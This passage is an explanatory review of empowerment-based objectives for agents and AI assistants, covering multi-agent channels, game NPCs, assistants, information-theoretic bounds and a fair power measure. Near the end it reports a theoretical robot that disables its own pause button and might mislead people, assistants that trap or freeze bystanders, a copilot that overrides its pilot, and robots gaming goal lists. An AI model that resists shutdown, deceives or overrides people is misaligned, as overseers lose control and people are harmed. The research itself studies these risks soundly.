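| It keeps still | 1 |
| It presses 1 one time in ten, unseen | 0.531 |
| It chooses evenly, but whoever reads the lamp also sees its choice | 1 |
| It tries to leave the first agent as little influence as possible | 0 |

Assuming that other agents keep still is reasonable when their policies are settled and narrow, but it overstates what an agent could do when the others are still exploring. Using another agent's known policy gives a more accurate figure until that policy changes. Seeing the other agent's choice is like knowing which room one is in when a partner copies one's actions in one room and does the opposite in the other. Assuming the worst case gives a guaranteed minimum, but it is too pessimistic if the other agent is cooperative.

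The agents could also coordinate, in which case one has to calculate a capacity for the pair, here 1 bit, and decide how to divide it.

### Information that collides

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, analyse the exclusive-or channel and several others. They observe that information from different agents' actions "collides" in the environment's next state, which acts as a choke point. Communications engineers call such a system a multiple-access channel, in which several transmitters share one receiver. The paper compares the channel's capacity when the agents choose independently and when they can coordinate through shared information.

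With the exclusive-or, the pair can convey at most 1 bit whether or not the agents coordinate, but coordination lets them divide that influence better, for example by taking turns. In another channel, the outcome is the agents' choice if they match and a coin toss if they do not. When one agent varies its choices, the other's influence weakens but does not disappear. An agent has a capacity of 0.322 bits if the other always makes the same choice and 0.189 bits if the other makes each choice with equal probability. Together, the agents can convey at most 0.5 bits if they choose independently, and 1 bit if they follow a shared signal and always match.

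In a numerical search over channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, coordination at most doubled the capacity. But Capdepuy and colleagues prove that an observer who already knows the shared signal can learn no more from the outcome than if the agents had acted independently.

They also place two agents on a line of tiles. Each can step left, step right or stay, but the two cannot occupy the same tile.

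| Starting position | Pair's capacity, choosing independently (bits) | Pair's capacity, coordinating (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |

When the agents are two tiles apart, each can reach three distinct results, which gives it 1.58 bits, and both can use their full capacity at once. Individual empowerments add up to the pair's capacity when the agents affect separate parts of the environment. When the agents are touching, one agent has 1 bit if its neighbour stays and 1.58 bits if the neighbour steps away, because it can then also move into the vacated tile. If the agents do not have the option to stay, the pair's capacity is 2 bits from every starting position, and coordination does not increase it.

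### Freedom and constraint in a crowd

On the line of tiles, other agents can only get in the way, but an earlier paper, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007), found that they can also raise empowerment. It reports three experiments on grids whose opposite edges join.

In the first, two L-shaped agents moved on an 8 × 8 grid, and a move failed if it would have made them overlap. Each agent sensed its own position, with some noise, and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's position. Whenever the agents could collide, their empowerment was higher the more they sensed of each other. It also rose with body size at first, but fell when the agents were so large that they blocked each other most of the time.

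These gains come partly from how empowerment was measured. All the values were tiny, at most about 0.012 bits, because the calculation used one distribution over actions for all starting positions and ignored where the agent started. An agent that starts in an unknown cell of an edgeless grid is equally likely to end up in any cell, whichever way it steps, so its empowerment is 0 unless it can bump into something. An agent that knew where it started and had a reliable sensor could tell its four moves apart and would have 2 bits of empowerment without meeting another agent.

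In the second experiment, many agents moved at random, and each sensed only how many others were nearby in each of four directions. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density. It was lowest when the grid was almost empty, because moving changed nothing the agent could sense, or almost full, because the agent could not move. The low empowerment of isolated agents again depends on the sensor, since these agents could not perceive their own positions. When the calculation took the agent's current sensor reading into account, the density that gave the highest empowerment depended on the sensor's range. Capdepuy and colleagues tentatively compare this to a biological niche, the environment that suits an organism's particular abilities.

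In the third experiment, 1,000 agents acted on their empowerment. Each sensed the number of agents in the 7 × 7 square around it and moved towards the reading with the highest empowerment in past data. After every million moves, the researchers recalculated the empowerment associated with each reading from all the data so far. The agents formed dense clusters, membrane-like rings, regular patterns of holes and groups that pulsed. In one run, empowerment rose rapidly between about the 65th and 130th recalculations, and again after about the 700th.

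Capdepuy and colleagues suggest that the agents' behaviour created structures that then reinforced the behaviour. None of the structures they describe lasted, because new data eventually led to a new rule of movement. The agents changed the quantity they had estimated when they acted on their estimates.

### Treating other agents as interference

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* calculates all the agents' capacities together instead of taking the other agents' behaviour from past data. It treats each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future state, and the other agents' actions as noise. The method has four steps.

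1. Start from the path the system would follow if no agent acted, and calculate how a small action by each agent would change every agent's state at the end of the planning period.
2. Give each agent a limited budget for the size of its hypothetical actions, and let it spread this budget over the actions in the way that conveys the most information, given the noise it currently faces from the others.
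3. Repeat this for each agent in turn until the distributions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution.
4. Calculate each agent's empowerment at this equilibrium.

Communications engineers call the second step water-filling, because the budget flows first to where the signal is clearest. In the simplest case, with one action and one sensed quantity, an agent's empowerment is

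E = ½ ln [ 1 + S / (N + I) ],

where S is the strength of the agent's own signal, N is the sensor noise and I is the interference from others. With S = 9 and N = 1, empowerment is 1.151 nats if there is no interference and 0.321 nats if a second, equally strong agent contributes I = 9. Doubling both agents' strength raises each one's empowerment only to 0.333 nats. Unlike in the exclusive-or example, interference weakens an agent's influence but does not remove it completely.

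When calculating empowerment, the method assumes that the other agents vary their actions in whatever way would give them the most influence. When choosing an action, each agent instead assumes that the others do nothing. The others actually move towards states of higher empowerment, so neither assumption is accurate.

The first test environment has two pendulums whose tips are connected by an elastic tendon. Each agent can turn its own hinge and senses only its own angle, and the calculation covers the next 1.3 seconds. The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque and counted a pendulum as upright if it was within 1 radian of vertical.

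When both agents were egoistic (each maximised its own empowerment), the result depended on their relative strength. A much stronger agent tended to reach the upright position and hold it, while the tendon held the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could both get upright, but each then generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. Neither agent got upright with a torque below about 0.5.

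In another version of the experiment, the right-hand agent was altruistic and maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent then got upright over a much wider range of torques than with an egoistic partner. It needed less torque of its own as the right-hand agent's torque increased.

The second environment is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed. The Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking, turns each agent towards the average heading of its neighbours. Each agent can also adjust how fast it turns, but it senses only its own heading. An order parameter measures how closely the headings agree, and is 1 when all agents head the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out.

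| Control | Order parameter | Average empowerment | Resulting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flocking model only) | Approaches 1 | Falls steadily | One shared heading |
| Every agent egoistic | Stays near 0 | Remains much higher | Two streams in opposite directions |

In an aligned flock, an agent has little control over its own heading. The egoistic agents avoided this without scattering. They started with random headings, formed temporary threads, and then settled into a band that contained both streams.

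In a third run, with 100 agents, one leader was egoistic and all the others were altruists that maximised the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, the altruists aligned with one another, and the leader moved against them. The altruists gave up their own freedom of direction so that the leader could differ from the group.

The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of agents. For larger groups, leaving out distant pairs may reduce it, because most pairs in the flock barely affect each other. In three random states, the average influence between agents less than 1.76 units apart was about 700 times that between agents 1.76 to 3.52 units apart, and beyond that it was negligible.

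The pendulum results are more convincing than the flock results because they cover a grid of torque limits, while the paper shows individual runs for the flock. Neither environment includes a task reward, so the experiments cannot show whether egoistic empowerment would help or harm a group with a task. The two streams may depend on the choice of sensor. An earlier method, in which agents maximised the number of different scenes they could come to see, produced aligned and cohesive flocks instead.

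### A companion that counts the player's empowerment

The altruistic agents ignored their own empowerment, but a designer can also combine several agents' empowerments in one objective. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) defines such an objective for any number of agents. It is a weighted sum of the acting agent's own expected empowerment and that of the others. A positive weight on another agent's empowerment should lead the acting agent to support that agent, and a negative weight should lead it to obstruct that agent. The values are expectations because the acting agent cannot be sure what the others will do next.

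Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, test the supportive version in a simple dungeon game. The companion is a non-player character (NPC), which the computer controls. It looks two moves ahead and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × companion-to-player transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's own empowerment.

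Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can affect the player's sensor, not the player's next action. It is meant to keep the companion where it can affect what the player perceives, and so can help.

This term made the companion stay near the player. The companion has fewer distinct moves in a narrow corridor, so its own empowerment alone would have kept it in the middle of a room. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3, it followed the player through the corridor. It preferred the cells diagonal to the player because standing directly in the way lowers the player's empowerment.

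The companion also shot enemies that threatened the player. At first it did so only when it could foresee the player's death within its next two moves, because an injured character has as many options as a healthy one. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore changed the companion's model so that a character's actions become less likely to succeed as its health declines. When enemies threatened both characters at once, the companion saved itself first if the player would survive the next hit, but sacrificed itself if the player had only one health point left.

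Another problem was that the companion treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so it tended to flee from the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" rule that excludes from the companion's model of the player any action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. The companion was then more likely to stay within range, even though the player had not changed.

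The evidence is qualitative. The researchers watched the companion in a few scenarios they had designed and chose weights that worked in all of them. They did not test the companion with human players, and they acknowledge that the same weights might fail in another game.

### Who controls a shared variable

Transfer empowerment can be measured from either agent to the other, and the direction matters when both agents can affect the same thing. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) simulates a robot that shuts down when a person comes too close. The person can stop the robot by approaching it, so the person's transfer empowerment to the robot's sensors is higher in a ring around the person, where the robot's own empowerment begins to drop.

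Salge and Polani conclude that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. The exclusive-or example shows that this limit applies to control the agents exercise, since both agents can have full potential control of the lamp as long as neither uses it.

The robot's loss of empowerment depends on its model of the person. In one version of the simulation, the robot modelled the person as walking towards the upper left, and its empowerment map changed although the room and the robot stayed the same. A predictable person adds less noise, and the robot can keep more empowerment near them if it stays on the side they are walking away from. A robot that maximises only its own empowerment will therefore tend to avoid people it cannot predict.

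Salge and Polani prefer to maximise transfer empowerment from person to robot, which keeps the robot where the person can influence it. Maximising it from robot to person, as the game companion does, could give a robot a reason to take control away from the person. Their preferred direction also rewards the robot for reacting reliably to the person. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see the person, and transfer empowerment was highest where the robot had a clear view.

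### An adversary that takes options away

Changing the sign of the weight on the player's empowerment turns the companion into an opponent. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gives the player's empowerment a weight of −0.5, the NPC's own empowerment 0.5 and the NPC's transfer empowerment to the player 0.1. The NPC looks three moves ahead.

The NPC's behaviour depended on which actions it had. On a platform surrounded by lava, an NPC that could only move approached the player and blocked its path. When it could also push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back. When it could also heal, it pushed the player into the lava and then healed the player just enough to prevent death, leaving the player too weak to return to the platform. Keeping the player alive raised the NPC's own empowerment, because the NPC could still affect the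 player, while the player's empowerment stayed low. With less weight on its own empowerment, the NPC let the player die.

The transfer term, which had kept the companion close enough to help, also kept the opponent where it could harm the player, though not always nearby. In a level with gun turrets, the NPC stayed beside the switches that fired them and triggered the right one as the player passed. When the player came closer, it left the switches to attack directly, but if it had less health, it stayed there and shot from a distance.

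The weights also changed the NPC's behavior. With a ranged weapon and the default weights, the NPC stayed in its own area and shot the player only if the player entered. With a weight of −1 on the player's empowerment and little or no weight on its own, it hunted the player down. These are again observations of a few designed scenarios, without measurements of how well the NPC played.

The NPC's model of the player, like the companion's, gave every action the same probability. It therefore treated stepping into the lava as just as likely as staying on the platform, even though a player who wants to win would avoid the lava. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest modelling the player as someone who also maximises empowerment, and eventually inferring the player's goals. They advise against assuming that the player wants to minimise the NPC's empowerment, because many players would rather avoid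 an enemy than fight it.

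## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment: influence that serves no goal

The companion in the dungeon game protected the player's options without knowing what the player wanted. Researchers have built assistants for people on the same principle, because an assistant that guesses a person's goal can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that the goal is behind door B and opens only that one. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would have no reason to open door A, which is too small for the person, or door D, which leads to the same place as C.

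Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and a robot moved the blocks without being able to see the person's goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal.

| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 100% |
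| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference worked better when the robot considered two candidate goals and one of them was the true goal. Starting from the centre, the person reached the goal in 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when the robot maximised empowerment. When the candidates did not include the true goal or were too numerous, the robot inferring goals sometimes moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, and because waiting gave the robot no further evidence, it left the block there. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block, because it filled a cell that the person could otherwise enter.

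### What the assistants compute

In the grid, Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. This equals the capacity if only the person's moves vary, each sequence of moves can lead to only one end state, and the sample includes every reachable end state.

This was too slow for their second test, in which people steered a simulated spacecraft, the Lunar Lander, with help from a computer copilot. They instead used a proxy, the variance of the lander's final position over ten random sequences of actions. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Two possible positions ten units apart have a variance of 25 and give 1 bit of empowerment, while five positions one unit apart have a variance of 2 and give 2.32 bits. Random gusts would also raise the variance without giving the pilot any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge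 that the proxy assumes equal noise everywhere.

Twenty people flew 50 episodes with each of two copilots. They landed in 33% of episodes when the copilot's reward included the proxy and in 17% when it did not. They also found parts of the task easier with the proxy, but the difference in how much control they felt was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The proxy needed a small weight. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, presumably because a lander on the ground can't reach any other position.

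Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use realised information instead. They reward the assistant with the person's "effective empowerment", which Song and colleagues later measured in language-model agents. They estimate it from how much the person's action helps trained networks recognise the true future state.

The paper also describes the information geometrically, as the distance from the average future to the furthest future that any one action leads to. This holds only when the action distribution achieves capacity. If a sender goes left 90% of the time and the receiver copies it exactly, the sender transmits 0.469 bits, but the distance for its rarer move, measured as a divergence, is 3.32 bits. The geometry therefore describes potential influence, not the actual influence that the algorithm rewards.

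Myers and colleagues tested the method with simulated people. In grids with five or more blocks, it earned more reward than AvE, which did worse than a random assistant. In three layouts of Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the method averaged 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for a random assistant.

They also connect the measure to reward. Over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so raising effective empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for that reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so no part of the environment is less likely to matter than any other. Myers and colleagues warn that pursuing a goal can reduce a person's options. For example, a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant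 should not stop them from having a child for that reason.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Their method does not compute empowerment directly. It takes human-written programs, chooses a random point in each, and uses a language model to calculate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25, so the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

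The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about what the program will become, so the assistant can write it and leave the decisions to the person. Unpredictability is a proxy here for realised information. The state is the program text, so everything the person types appears in the next state, and the information in a keystroke equals its entropy. But text can be hard to predict without being important, such as a variable name that makes no difference to what the program does.

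In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results are good evidence that stopping early helps, but weaker evidence that empowerment explains why, since an assistant that stops when the next words are uncertain will also make fewer mistakes.

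### Directed information

None of these objectives depends on whether the person can use the added influence for anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far influence and success can diverge. Because their analysis covers several steps in which the person can respond to what happens, it requires *directed information*.

Write A₁, …, A_T for the person's actions over T steps and ξ for the trajectory, the sequence of states S₀, …, S_T. The directed information from actions to trajectory is

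I(A → ξ | s) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t ; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over the steps t from 1 to T. Each term is the information that the actions up to step t carry about the state at step t, for an observer who already knows the earlier states.

Ordinary mutual information between the two sequences also counts the effect of states on actions. Suppose a lamp goes on or off at random, and the person then presses a matching button that does nothing. An observer can infer the lamp's state from the button press, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The directed information is 0, because no press helps predict a later state.

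### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suppose that the person has one of N possible goals, all equally likely as far as an observer knows, and write G for the goal. They prove that

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s).

From left to right, the terms are a lower bound calculated from how reliably the person can attain each goal, the information that the trajectory reveals about the goal, the realised directed information, and empowerment. Empowerment here is the largest directed information that any way of acting could achieve, including ways that respond to earlier states.

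The inequality on the right holds because the maximisation is over ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the possible goals, is one of them.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The difference between its two sides is

I(A → ξ | s) − I(G; ξ | s) = I(A → ξ | G, s),

which is the directed information that remains once the observer knows the goal. It comes from variation in the person's behaviour that the goal does not explain, such as exploration or mistakes, and is never negative.

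If the person pursues each goal deterministically, this remainder is zero. Suppose there are four rooms, and the person always walks straight to the one they want. An observer who doesn't know which room that is learns 2 bits from the walk. An observer who does know can predict every action from the goal and the states so far, and so learns nothing more from the actions. The person decides where to go in both cases. An assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would therefore get no reward for helping someone who always had the same goal and took the best route, for the same reason that information rewards conflict with exploitation.

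For the inequality on the left, suppose that no trajectory attains more than one of the goals. An observer can then guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. If e is the average probability of failing to attain the goal, the guess is wrong at most that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain an observer can remain when a guess is usually right. It gives the floor

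B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. With four goals that the person attains 90% of the time, the floor is 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 = 1.37 bits. At 25%, the success rate of choosing a room at random, it falls to 0, and it stays there for lower rates.

### Seven switches and four rooms

High attainment thus guarantees that the other three quantities are high, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about the rest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example we can picture as a hall with four rooms and a panel of seven switches. The person wants to enter one of the rooms and has three steps to do so. A robot can either make the switches work and lock the doors, or unlock the doors and disconnect the switches.

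If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each of the three steps. That makes 8³ = 512 distinguishable trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at any step and then stays there, or can stay in the hall for all three steps. That makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| Quantity | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 9 | 3.70 |
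| Realised directed information (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| Information about the goal (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| Floor from attainment (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of attaining the goal | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, and the person never reaches a room. It would make the same choice if only the final state counted, as in the original definition of empowerment, because the switches offer 64 final settings (6 bits) and the doors offer five final positions (2.32 bits). The difference grows with more time, and over ten steps the trajectory values are 30 bits for the switches and 5.36 bits for the doors.

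Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the warning to assistants like that of Myers and colleagues, whose objective also contains no goals. In this example, however, realised information ranks the two options correctly. The person keeps trying the locked doors and ignores the switches, so the switches add nothing to the robot's objective. Effective empowerment is safer here because it depends on what the person actually does. The robot would choose wrongly only if the person started to play with the switches, perhaps out of idleness or curiosity, since that could generate up to 9 bits.

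### Scrambled controls

Realised information fails in a different case. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button produces the correct result 90% of the time, and otherwise the device stops without revealing which button the person pressed. The trajectory then carries 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the wires, each button produces the other result. The trajectory still carries 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well. But the person still presses the same buttons, so they never attain the goal, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

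With only these two buttons and one step, realised information and empowerment are also 0.9 bits before and after the swap. Mutual information depends on how distinguishable the results are, not on which action produces which result. An assistant that maximised any of the three quantities would therefore have no reason to repair the wiring.

A person who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed again, so the example matters most where people cannot easily relearn the controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan met the same problem in 2022 with interfaces whose keys an algorithm can reassign. Their solution added a reward for commands that depend consistently on the situation, which works only if people give less consistent commands when an interface is unintuitive. A measure of attainment does not need this assumption, because it falls as soon as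 the wrong result appears.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two statistics in the logs. One is P, the share of sessions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is K, the average number of candidate goals that a session satisfied, whether or not the person was pursuing them. If q = K/N is the rate at which a session would satisfy a goal by chance, then

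I(G; ξ | s) ≥ P log₂ (P/q) + (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P)/(1 − q) ].

With four goals and P and K both 0.9, the floor is 1.50 bits. But if all of those successes went to the wrong goal, P would be 0, K would still be 0.9, and the floor would be 0.37 bits. A positive floor is therefore reassuring only when P is higher than q. The researchers recommend using the floor for monitoring but warn against training on it, because rewarding a system for a measurement makes that measurement unreliable.

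### How often the measures disagree

The switches and the swapped wires are extreme cases. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and realised information 0.497, and both measures ranked the same state best in 57.8% of environments. All the realised information was about the goal, because the person pursued each of the five possible goals deterministically. The floor on this information averaged 0.274 bits, and ranked the same state best as realised information did in only 41.8% of environments. The chain held in all 50,000 states.

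Noise caused most of the uncertainty about the goal that remained after an observer saw the trajectories. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. Random outcomes left 1.687 bits, and another 0.138 bits remained because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

The researchers point out that these conditions favour agreement between empowerment and information about the goal. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the person's influence was irrelevant, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the desired outcome, so none of it was misdirected. The rank correlation between the two measures also fell as environments grew, from 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions. Agreement could be much lower in real environments, where most of what a person can change has nothing to do with their goals.

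### Bystanders

An assistant can also give one person useful influence by taking it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective accounted for the bystander.

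The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted a bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
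| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered bystanders in 27% to 56% of layouts, and those that used goal inference did so in 49% to 96%. The difference between the objectives was significant only for the two assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant using goal inference froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

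In one of the layouts with the largest losses, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

The last example shows how much the result depends on comparing the trained assistant with one that moves boxes at random. The random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves the bystander alone can count as harmful. The definition also covers any decrease, however small. If the researchers applied it without a threshold, an assistant with no systematic effect would have counted as harmful in about half of the layouts. The rates are therefore better evidence that the choice of objective matters than of how much bystanders lose.

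Yang and colleagues define empowerment under the agents' actual policies. That value would be close to zero, because the state includes each person's goal and a shortest-path planner's actions are then nearly determined. Their algorithm instead computes information under uniform actions, which is neither realised information nor capacity. It tries each first action equally often, then moves everyone at random for the rest of a three-step window. The result depends on where the assistant has left the boxes and where it is standing, but not on how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

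They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. When two people's channels interfere, an assistant cannot always protect both, so its objective has to specify how much of one person's influence to give up for another's.

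### Measuring what a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose replacing channel capacity with a measure based on goals. The robot does not try to find out which goal a person has. For each goal g in a list of possible ones, it calculates C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of others. The person's power is then

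power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list and ζ is greater than 1. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent favours reliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider the natural choice, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

This measure handles both earlier examples correctly if the list contains only the goals described there. The person has 2 bits of power with the working doors and minus infinity with the working switches, because in that case they can achieve none of the listed goals. For the two buttons, power is 0.70 bits with the correct wiring and minus infinity after the swap.

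Because the calculation allows for mistakes, it also limits how many options are useful. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who sometimes picks the wrong item, and does so more often when the menu is longer. If the person is e³ (about 20) times as likely to pick the right item as any single wrong one, power is highest with 19 items, and the person gets the one they want about 53% of the time.

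The person's mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. If the person errs 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, asking once raises the discounted probability of getting the intended result from 0.891 to 0.964. Asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, because it adds delay and gives the person more chances to answer wrongly.

For several people, the robot does not simply add up their power. It maximises a total that gives extra weight to those with the least:

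total = − log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power),

where the sum runs over people and ξ here is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective resists inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1 bit, while one person with 4 bits and another with none give −0.09 bits. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for the other losing their whole bit. An assistant with this objective would have a strong reason not to trap a bystander, provided that its designers included the bystander among the people it counts.

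The full objective also covers people's future power, which gives the robot a reason to preserve itself. In one of the paper's models, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working if the chance that the person will use it at any opportunity is below about 1 in 11. If the button would destroy the robot, the robot disables it unless the person is very unlikely to press it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. They derive all this behaviour from theory and small models, and leave tests at realistic scale to later work.

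### Which goals to count

The attainment measure's main weakness is that it depends on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, so the list for the hall must cover the switch settings. Suppose it contains the four rooms and one broad goal, "stay in the hall", which covers every setting. With three steps and almost no discount for delay, the person has 2.32 bits of power when the doors work and 0 when the switches work. If the list instead treats every state as a separate goal, the working doors still give 2.32 bits. But the working switches now give 6 bits, because the person can reach 64 settings, so the robot again locks the doors.

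Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state as a goal instead of drawing up a list. They want to avoid a list because it can give some goals too much weight by dividing them into many variants, and because someone could manipulate it. But the division would then depend on how finely the robot's world model describes each state. A model that recorded the position of every dust particle would make dust count for more than rooms.

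They also suggest deriving the goals from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. This would probably leave out most of the useless switches, but it would make the measure depend on how well the models represent unusual people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and goal lists, which would let a robot report that people have a lot of power when they have little. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this measure can game the choice of goals, and they are studying the problem and a possible fix in a companion manuscript.

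A robot could also learn from a person's behaviour which goals are likely and weight them accordingly. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between their approach and ordinary goal inference. The switches would then count for less as the robot saw the person ignore them. But this would also bring back some of the risk that Du and colleagues wanted to avoid, because a robot nearly certain that the person wanted door B would have little reason to open door C.
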